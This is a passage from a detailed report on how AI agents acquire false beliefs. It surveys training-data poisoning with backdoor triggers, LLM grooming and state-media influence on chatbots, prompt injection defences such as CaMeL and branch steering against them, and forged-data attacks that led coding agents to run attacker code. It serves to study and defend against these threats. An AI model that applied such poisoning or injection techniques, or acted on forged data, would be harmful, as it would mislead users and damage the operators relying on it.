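Both simulators were also biased towards predicting success. Of the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen-AgentWorld gave the right exit code for 49% and Code World Model for 1%. When the researchers asked for running times, both simulators underestimated them in 95% of cases. An agent that trusted such an estimate could tie up its own machine, so a false belief about running time can cause a denial of service.

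Protection against prompt injection doesn't solve this. Qwen-AgentWorld was good at ignoring injected commands, predicting the right output for 96% of the scripts that contained them, but it still failed on most scripts that depended on information it didn't have. Authentication wouldn't help either, because the simulator is the one the operator installed.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating the simulator as untrusted. The agent's software should look up facts such as the date or the network state on the real machine, give them to the simulator, and make the real run use the same values. Running the simulation several times can reveal that a result depends on chance, but it may not expose a wrong assumption that every run shares. If such an error gets through, limits on time and memory can contain some of the damage. The researchers know of no public agent system that relies on such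 a simulator yet, so for now this is a risk to consider when designing one.

### A procedure for checking tool results

The order of these steps matters, because a comparison between two answers is worth little if the operator doesn't know which tools produced them.

1. Authenticate the tool. Let the agent choose only from an approved list, over encrypted connections that verify the server. Fix the versions of the libraries that each tool depends on, as well as the version of the tool itself. Store its responses to a set of test requests, then repeat a secret selection regularly and after every reinstall. Real sales figures change daily, so the retail company would need a fixed test table for this.

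2. Check that each value belongs to its name. The tool should return the store's identifier and the rows behind each total, so that ordinary software can add them up again. For a question about the highest revenue, the software has to do this for every store. If an attacker had left Store A's $310,000 alone and cut Store B's figure to $290,000, a check of Store A would pass and the answer would still be wrong.

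3. Query the source by another path. Read the original rows instead of asking for the same summary again, and use a different tool, server and login where possible. A repeated query helps only if the fault has gone away. Two paths that lead to the same altered table will agree with each other, and how much agreement should count depends on how independent the sources are, which a later section works out. A second query can easily double the time a task takes, so it makes sense to reserve this step for answers that someone will act on.

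4. Record disagreements and act on them outside the model. Save both results with the query, the time and the tool versions, and have the software hold back any action that depends on the disputed value. The agent may not mention the conflict to anyone. Abandoning the task at every disagreement would be too blunt, however. In a small ToxicBench test of 20 numerical tasks, an agent that declined whenever its two attempts disagreed never accepted a false result unchecked, but it completed only 65% of the tasks when nothing was wrong. With a good record, a person can settle the disputed value, see whether the same tool keeps causing conflicts, and find the earlier answers that relied on it.

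## Recognising influence operations aimed at models

An attacker who can't reach a company's documents or tools can still publish on the open web, where a model may read it. An influence operation is an organised effort to shift what an audience believes, and some now seem to target AI models. The retail company's sales figures are private, so nobody could use web content to change its agent's answer about which store sells the most. But the company might also ask the agent whether a foreign supplier is reliable or a shipping route is safe, and nearly everything the agent finds on those questions will have been written by strangers.

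### Two paths from a web page to an answer

Published text can influence a model's beliefs through training or live search. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, so a claim that appears on enough pages can end up in the model's weights. There it has no link to its source, and it may stay until the developer trains the model again. With live search, the agent fetches pages while answering, so it can pick up a false claim on the day someone publishes it. The claim then enters only the context, not the weights.

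Live search is most vulnerable in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, because planted documents there have hardly any competition. In the retrieval experiments described earlier, planted documents had to outrank genuine ones.

"LLM grooming" is the common name for flooding the web with text so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat it. The term causes confusion because it covers text that reaches a model through training data as well as text it finds through web search. An audit that questions a chatbot with web access often can't show which path produced a false answer. Filtering search results doesn't change a belief stored in the model's weights.

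### Poisoning training data for each goal

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), was an early study that examined both attack goals. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, replacing 0.1% of it with poisoned documents that imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. They then trained each model further to make it a helpful chatbot.

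For capability denial, the user's message in these conversations contained a trigger, a string of characters the attacker had chosen, and the assistant replied with random symbols. The finished models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

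Belief manipulation needed no trigger, so it affected every user who asked about the targeted products or facts. The researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. In the poisoned conversations, the assistant always favoured the attacker's side. The researchers then tested each pair with new wordings and counted a success if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than its opposite. The poisoned models leaned towards the attacker's answers on both products and facts.

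Training from scratch is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses of poisoned data only for denial, their most potent attack. It still worked at 0.001%, or about one million of the 100 billion tokens. Without the minimum dose for belief manipulation, the study can't show that denial needs less poisoned data. Filtering might make denial the harder attack, because a perplexity filter could catch its random symbols but would probably pass a fluent sentence about printers written to manipulate beliefs.

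A year later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged the practice of measuring poison as a percentage of training data. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens and found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every size. A fixed percentage would have required about 43 times as much poison for the largest dataset as for the smallest.

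That result concerns backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, as in the denial attack above. It doesn't show that a fixed number of documents could change a model's answers for all users. A trigger can be a string that appears nowhere else in the training data, whereas a false claim about the Nile has to compete with every accurate page about the river, and larger datasets contain more of those pages.

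### State media in the training data

Governments may not need to plant text in training data to influence models, because state media articles can end up there anyway. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public collection of Chinese-language training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

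The training data of commercial models apparently included this material too. When given the first ten words of distinctive phrases from the articles, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the test on newer models and found substantially higher completion rates.

The researchers gave the open model Llama 2 13B extra training on scripted articles to see whether such text changes its answers. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese-language answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics had a weaker effect. A more favourable answer is not always false, but the original model affirmed that China is an autocracy and the trained model denied it. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence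 on commercial models has so far been indirect and unintentional.

When independent publishers block the programs that collect web pages, government-controlled outlets can make up more of what remains. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supplies only about 0.2 to 0.6% of pages in English-language web collections. But among those state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and much of the final jump came after independent outlets began blocking collection. State outlets supply a much larger share of pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of all those collected in Uyghur.

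These shares are larger than the 0.1% in the poisoning experiment, but the figures aren't comparable. The experiment's poisoned data repeated a small set of comparisons in chat format, while state media text covers topics from elections to football.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in an audit that the network had 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. The copy of the audit in the AI Incident Database includes an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. One of the sites had fewer than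 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots, because it published so many articles for so few readers. In March, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objecting that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones, and had counted answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, for 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Another count found that 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, four of them to support the falsehood.

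The number of Pravda citations depended heavily on the type of question. Five questions came from NewsGuard and produced 14 of the citations, while five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories produced 20. Three questions about broad claims that major outlets had already debunked produced none. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite these sites because nothing better is available, and that successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of question.

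This is good evidence that the network's reach was narrow in April 2025, but much weaker evidence about intent. An operation that deliberately filled data voids would also get most of its citations on obscure questions. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) refers to research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such gaps, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially. Data voids and grooming are therefore compatible explanations, because the void explains why the page reaches the model and grooming would explain why somebody wrote it.

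### What the newest audits measured

Audits from the second half of 2026 give rates from 4% to about 70%, largely because they asked different things.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. NPR and NewsGuard asked about each one neutrally ("did this happen?") and again as if it were true ("why did this happen?"). Six chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

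The British think tank Demos tested how five AI models responded to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results. Of 3,000 answers, about one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming their origin, and 52% refuted them.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately looked for the worst case by building questions from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers, though often with a warning or a rebuttal.

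The largest audit measured citations instead of false claims. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a November study from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian.

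| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Answers repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 10 narrow questions and 3 broad ones | Answers supporting the claim | 5% |
| NPR | 15 recent falsehoods, each asked in two ways | Answers that failed to debunk the claim fully | About 25% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Answers supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
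| GDI | Claims from known data voids | Answers repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Election questions in three languages | Answers citing a hostile-state source | 4.0% to 34.6% |

The gap narrows when the results are counted in more similar ways. When Claude repeated a claim in GDI's test, it presented the claim as true 28% of the time, and Mistral did so 48% of the time. Those answers make up about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. NPR's 25% includes muddled answers that contained some correct information, so the share that simply endorsed a falsehood must be lower.

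NewsGuard's regular audits may be better for tracking changes over time because they test false claims currently in the news. The rate at which chatbots repeated these claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025), and was just over 28% in January 2026 (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The claims and some of the chatbots also changed, so these figures don't measure improvement in the models alone.

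None of these rates is the chance that an ordinary user gets a false answer. That depends on how often people ask about data voids:

share of answers that are false = v × a + (1 − v) × b

Here v is the share of questions that fall in a data void, a is the error rate on those questions, and b is the error rate on all others. Suppose a is 20%, as for Claude in GDI's test, and b is zero. If one question in 1,000 falls in a void, two answers in 10,000 will be false. Google made a similar objection to NPR, calling its questions rare and unrepresentative. But an agent that tracks which Ukrainian villages have changed hands may work almost entirely in data voids, and its overall error rate would then be close to a.

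### Where data voids don't explain the result

The Latvian study doesn't fit the data-void explanation well, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the assistants had other material to choose from. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest. Hostile citations did not become more frequent as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute the difference mainly to how the assistants select sources in each language, not to a coordinated campaign. They found a similar pattern in Russian-language answers about Sweden's election.

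The answers in that study were generally factual, so a citation alone is weak evidence of a false belief. Li and colleagues tested more directly how such sources affect answers. They asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and varied what the models could retrieve. Retrieval from state media reduced agreement with an answer key based on Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and increased it in only 2. Retrieval from Wikipedia increased agreement in 7 of 8 settings, but this result is less meaningful because the answer key was also based on Wikipedia.

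Answers differed most across languages when each drew only on the matching country's English-language state media. Pooling the media of all the countries that claimed a territory made the answers more consistent but produced the lowest agreement with the answer key. An operator therefore can't cancel out one government's propaganda just by adding its rival's.

Publishing a correction only partly fills a void. Researchers told NPR that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after the charity wrote about those claims.

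### Products and recommendations

Companies also have a motive to influence models, because they want models to recommend their products. The product comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' experiment show that poisoned training data can create such a preference, at least in small models. Sellers can influence models more quickly through live search. As described earlier, made-up concepts influenced models' rankings in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, and a seller could put similar wording on its own product page without breaking into any system. It might also try to get a recommendation saved in an agent's memory, which a later section covers.

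Commercial manipulation is harder to score than political falsehood. A fact-checker can establish who shelled a monastery, but there is no agreed answer to which printer is most reliable, so testers often have no baseline for calculating a drift rate. They can instead have the agent rank the same products with and without the seller's pages and see whether the order changes. New products need extra care because almost everything written about them at launch may come from the maker.

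### Activists who want models to fail

Some people poison training data to make models less useful, without wanting anyone to believe a particular claim. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement that feeds misleading or corrupted material to future models for this purpose. Much of this material is false, but the goal is capability denial, and the activists succeed when people stop using the model.

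Ordinary quality tests should detect broad damage, as with the degraded classifiers mentioned earlier, and the developer can then remove the data or keep the older model. The activists could still cause false beliefs by accident if the damage is slight and the model retains a few of their invented facts.

Website owners might use a narrower form of denial to protect their work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could place a known trigger on its pages, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever it retrieved them. Anyone else who learned the trigger could put it on other pages.

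### Exposure, repetition and effect on people

An influence operation aimed at a model changes a person's mind only if the model reads the material (exposure) and repeats its claim to a user as true, and the user believes it. Evidence that one of these stages happened doesn't show that the next one did.

The Latvian figures measure exposure, while most of the other audits measure repetition. A recent case from the US midterm elections also involved repetition. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it. This shows that widely used products repeat falsehoods during a real campaign, not only when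 auditors test for it.

The audits did not follow real users, so they can't show an effect on anyone's opinions or votes. Waight and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models persuaded people, which makes an effect plausible, but Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in reliable news. In NPR's test, chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse.

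An agent that acts on its own can cause harm without persuading anyone. For example, the retail company's agent could drop a supplier because of an invented scandal, even if no person has read the story.

### Signs a defender can look for

**Many copies and one origin.** The Pravda sites republish the same outside material across many domains. Lawfare describes how specific terms, repeated across fringe sites, can fill a data void until AI systems pick them up. A defender can search for an unusual phrase from the claim and trace it to its earliest appearance. Honest news-agency stories are also widely copied, so it matters who published the claim first and whether anyone else checked it.

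**Missing coverage.** Some events would leave traces if they had really happened. In July 2026, Russian state media reported that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye. In one answer, Claude noted that every report it found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, and that it could find no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitors. Mistral simply answered yes to the same question.

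Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Checking the outlet's own website for the story would catch this kind of false attribution.

A defender can test whether an agent's answer changes by asking the same question in several languages, in neutral and leading forms, and more than once. Over eight attempts at a question about the capture of Volnoye, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of it to presenting it as fact. Such variation shows that the agent's belief is unstable and that a person should check it, though it doesn't prove that anyone is running a campaign.

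**Uncited sources.** In GDI's test, one of Claude's two web search methods produced no citations. An operator who counts only the links in finished answers would miss pages retrieved that way, so the log should record every page the agent retrieved.

Lists of known propaganda sites are useful for detecting exposure to those sites but less reliable for preventing false answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared for one. About as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 versus 13), though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

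The same weakness affects training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. The topic filter matters because propaganda spreads beyond its original sites. In the Chinese collection Waight and colleagues examined, only 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated articles came from a known government or news site.

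## Separating instructions from data, and what that leaves open

An agent that reads strangers' web pages will eventually read a hostile one, and the best-developed defences against such pages target prompt injection. Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to ignore commands in it, or remove the commands before the model sees them. They can also commit the agent to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. These defences limit what hostile content can make an agent do, but none checks whether the statements in that content are true.

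### Marking, training and filtering

Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example by wrapping it in tags or re-encoding it, and tells the model not to obey anything inside the marks. The Potemkin experiments used a looser version. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) reports that spotlighting's inventors cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. In later tests, *AgentShield* (2026) reports that spotlighting either gave no benefit or let more attacks succeed on three of four models.

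The protection relies on the assumption that the model will heed the marks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that for any reversible marking, some possible model would react to the marked text exactly as it would to the plain text.

Training tries to make that assumption true. Developers simulate attacks and reward the model for answering the user instead of the attacker. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found a flaw in the leading method, Meta-SecAlign. To preserve the model's abilities, it penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, including its original behaviour under attack, which was to obey. SecPO replaces that reference point with an ideal model defined by

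P_ideal(response | input with injected command) = P_original(response | same input without it)

The researchers could compute the right-hand side because they had inserted the commands themselves. They also trained on much stronger attacks, picking the best of 240 attempts. When an attacker had 800 tries at each task, the attack success rate was 8.8% against their model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Their model did about as well as before on nine benchmarks of ordinary work.

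A filter cleans the model's input without changing the model. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a small model that reads the user's request and the untrusted text, then returns the text without the injected commands. DataFilter needs the request because many harmless documents also contain instructions, such as an email listing the week's tasks. It reduced attack success from over 40% to about 2% and lowered the quality of ordinary work by about 1%. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that a program had optimised against the defence, and they expect the most sophisticated ones to get through.

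That expectation has a good basis. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and more than 95% against spotlighting.

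Even if all three methods worked perfectly, they would miss the swapped label, which contains no command. *PARSE* (2026) notes that spotlighting gives the model no signal when planted text imitates ordinary document content. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model carries out the injected task, so an agent that believed the swapped label would pass their test.

### When a defence drops true content

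These defences can also remove information that the agent needs. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta et al., 2026) found that models often resist a command by ignoring the text that contains it. In one test, the model has to list every university in a passage that includes an inserted question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that treats the question as an instruction answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Ordinary security tests give the last two models the same score.

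None of the 48 configurations tested did well at both resisting the question and keeping its content. After training with SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B obeyed the inserted text 0.7% of the time, down from 52.2%, but ignored it 29% of the time, up from 3.5%. SecPO may also teach models to ignore inserted text, since its ideal model answers as if that text weren't there. The nine benchmarks don't measure this kind of omission.

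A defence that discards text resembling commands could cause a false belief without any attacker. If a supplier's email says "stop selling the heaters from batch 12", an agent that removes the sentence as a suspicious command may tell the company that there are no product recalls.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions, so it doesn't rely on a model to resist commands. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models.

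Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
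2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees what the email says.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source, the email, and with who may read it.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter applies a rule that the company or user has set. If the address is a known contact, it sends the message, and otherwise it asks the user.

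A hidden instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox would fail because the program has no step that forwards mail. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. That is still dangerous when the variable is an address, so CaMeL added the tags and rules to Willison's original proposal.

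Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard prompt injection benchmark, with no successful attacks of the kind it covers. The same model without CaMeL completed 84%. The drop can be larger on other tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial tasks that several agents share, and CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

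The same study found that the guarantee can fail when agents delegate to one another. One agent may paste text from a database into a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. The researchers closed this gap by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

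### What an approved plan can still get wrong

Narisetty and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes harm carried by text alone, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. For the store question, the plan would be to query the sales table, pick the store with the highest revenue and tell the user. If the labels are swapped, every step still runs as approved and the user is told Store A.

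False values can also affect actions. Suppose the company asks its agent to order heaters from whichever approved supplier is cheapest, and one supplier's page shows a false price. The plan already includes comparing prices and placing an order, so the false price can determine which supplier the agent chooses without changing the plan. The rules allow the purchase because the supplier is approved and the total is under the spending limit.

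A plan with conditions gives an attacker more influence over what the agent does. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Such an agent can't know in advance what it will see, so its plan includes branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. When they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker can't add a step to the plan but uses a false observation to choose which approved step runs.

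Foerster and colleagues tried to catch the false observations by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by asking other models to confirm what the first had seen. Both checks failed against some of their attacks, and stricter settings interfered with legitimate tasks.

Planted claims sometimes fail even when no defense is in place. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. Separating instructions from data does not improve this kind of resistance, which comes from how the model weighs evidence.

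### Forged data instead of commands

An attacker can also exploit the agent's trust in its tools. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make a model mistake an outsider's text for information that a tool or website generated. For instance, anyone can write a comment on a public software project, but the site supplies the author's name. If the model misreads part of the comment as the site's record, a stranger's suggestion can appear to come from the project's maintainer. The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with a false belief about who made the suggestion.

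The attacks worked on widely used products. Three web agents (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser) clicked buttons the attacker had chosen. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ran an attacker's code because they believed a maintainer had recommended it. They also accepted malicious changes to a program because they believed they had already reviewed them. Asking the user for approval gave little protection because the agent's explanation repeated its mistake. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the problems the researchers reported.

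When six models were tested without an agent, the attacks succeeded 31 to 43% of the time with a common structured-data format and 33 to 100% with web page data. Choi and colleagues then ran 108 forged-data attacks and 935 command-based ones on an agent using GPT-5.2. With no added defence, the forged-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time and the command-based ones 0.2%. A detector trained to recognise injected commands flagged none of the forged data. These rates apply when the attacker knows how the agent formats its data, which the researchers could usually find out by inspecting the software.

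Several other defences helped, at very different costs:

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks each tool call against rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

The random codes work because an attacker can't guess them and so can't forge a field with the right code. They did not stop attacks that inserted a fake entry into a list, such as an extra transaction in an account history, when the agent was totaling the whole list.

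Without tags or rules, CaMeL's two-model design still let 25% of the attacks succeed, because the forged data caused the quarantined model to return wrong values. Tracking where data came from brought the rate to zero. The interpreter keeps the tags outside the model, where text can't change them. The model may treat a forged message as coming from a manager, but the interpreter still has a record that it came from a stranger's email and can refuse to act on it. This protection depends on the software never losing a tag. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% of the attacks through, and the researchers found a bug that dropped tags when the quarantined model extracted a value.

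The strict mode also tags values that untrusted data influenced only indirectly, for example by determining which step ran. This blocks the remaining routes for the attack, but it also marks much legitimate work as suspect, because much of what people want agents to do involves reading outside information and acting on it. The strict agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected one.

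A tag also shows only where a value came from, not whether it is accurate. If the false price appears on the supplier's real website, the tag is correct but the price is still wrong. If an attacker has altered the company's own sales table, the swapped label will probably carry a trusted tag.

### The case for limiting actions

People who favour this approach know that it leaves false beliefs in place. They argue that an agent usually does its worst harm through actions, such as leaking a record, deleting data or sending money, and that software can control actions with certainty. No one can offer the same certainty about what a model will believe. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that work. Narisetty and colleagues point out that database software once confused commands with data in a similar way, and that keeping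 the two structurally apart solved the problem after attempts to recognise malicious input had failed.

The argument is strongest where an agent has few possible actions and some of them are dangerous. For example, if software limits an invoice-paying agent to registered suppliers, $500 per payment and ten payments a day, the agent can lose at most $5,000 a day, whatever it has read. The company can calculate that maximum before it deploys the agent. A person can also inspect a fixed plan before the agent carries it out, as Foerster and colleagues note.

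The rules themselves have been tested less than this confidence might suggest. Narisetty and colleagues tried an attack designed to get around Progent, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than a standard attack. But they used only one small model and one type of attack. The CaMeL paper also describes ways its design can leak information.

Some tasks don't fit this approach. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any proposed meeting to the calendar, untrusted text has to determine the action. CaMeL can ask the user to approve each case, but people who see many such requests tend to start approving them without reading them.

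The approach fails most clearly when the agent's output is advice. Breitinger and colleagues consider agents that help investigators examine a suspect's phone or computer, where the suspect may have written much of the evidence. An agent that cannot change files or use the network can still put a false conclusion in the report that everyone relies on. The same is true of the store agent if it only answers questions. No sensible rule would forbid it from replying to the person who asked, and that person may then send the extra stock to Store A. Preventing that requires checking the claim against other evidence.

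## Comparing sources and checking claims

An agent can check a claim by consulting several sources and accepting the answer that most of them give. An attacker can interfere by silencing some of the sources or making them lie. Lies do more damage because silencing a source removes at most one correct answer, while making it lie also adds a wrong one.

### Why a lie counts twice

Suppose the retail company has seven independent records of which store had the highest revenue, such as till logs, bank deposits and tax filings. The agent reads all seven and takes a vote. An attacker makes s of the n sources unavailable and makes m others name Store A. The rest correctly name Store B, so the true answer gets n − s − m votes and the false one gets m. Store B wins if

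n − s − m > m, which is the same as n > s + 2m

When an agent settles a disagreement by majority vote among its sources, an attacker who silences an accurate source removes one vote for the correct claim. Making that source report the attacker's false claim also adds a vote for that claim, so the margin shifts by two votes rather than one.

With seven sources, the vote still gives the right answer if six don't respond and the seventh answers correctly, or if three give false answers and the other four all answer correctly. The table shows the combinations in between.

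| Sources silenced | Most liars the vote can survive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 |

If the attacker silences three sources and corrupts two, the two remaining honest sources only tie with the corrupted ones. If the attacker silences one more, Store A wins by two votes to one. Silencing honest sources therefore helps corrupted ones win the vote, and it may be easier than corrupting them, because an attacker can knock a record offline without changing what it contains.

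The agent can protect itself by requiring a minimum number of matching answers. If at most m sources lie, any answer given by m + 1 sources comes from at least one honest source. The true answer reaches that number when n − s − m ≥ m + 1, which is the same condition as before. This rule and a simple vote differ only when the condition fails. With two liars and four silenced sources, a simple vote returns Store A, but a rule that requires three matching answers returns nothing. The attacker still denies the company an answer but does not plant a false one. The rule's weakness is that the operator has to guess in advance how many sources might lie.

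Distributed systems engineers make the same distinction. A machine that stops responding has a crash fault, and one that gives wrong or inconsistent answers has a Byzantine fault. A system that reads a value from several copies needs f + 1 copies to tolerate f crashes, but 2f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine faults. Machines that have to agree among themselves usually need 3f + 1, because a faulty one can send different answers to different machines. An agent that reads the copies and takes the majority answer itself needs only 2f + 1.

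Coding theory, which deals with sending messages over unreliable channels, has the same inequality. An erasure is a symbol that the receiver knows is missing, and an error is a wrong symbol that looks normal. A code can repair both s erasures and m errors if every two valid messages differ in more than s + 2m positions. The simplest such code sends one symbol n times, so its valid messages differ in all n positions.

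When a document filter removes a planted document, it turns an error into an erasure and lowers s + 2m by one, but removing an honest document that had the answer raises it by one. A filter therefore improves the vote on any single question only if it removes more planted documents than useful honest ones.

### Answering from each document separately

When agents read all their documents together, a few false ones can mislead them even if most are accurate. In the Potemkin tests, one false passage in ten was enough to mislead agents about many claims. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a small Llama model whose retrieved passages were edited. The rate of fooled answers rose from 0.4% with no corrupted passages to 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. A planted document can also discredit the others, as in the single-document attacks described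 earlier.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed RobustRAG to prevent this. It gives the model one document at a time, and the model either answers from that document or replies "I don't know". For a multiple-choice question, ordinary software then counts how often the model gave each answer.

Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the documents again. A planted document can add only one to the count of any keyword, however persuasive it is. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word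 when reading each document.

RobustRAG comes with a certificate, which is a proof about a particular question. It guarantees that the answer will stay correct if an attacker inserts up to a set number of documents, whatever they contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. For a vote with m planted documents, the proof takes three steps:

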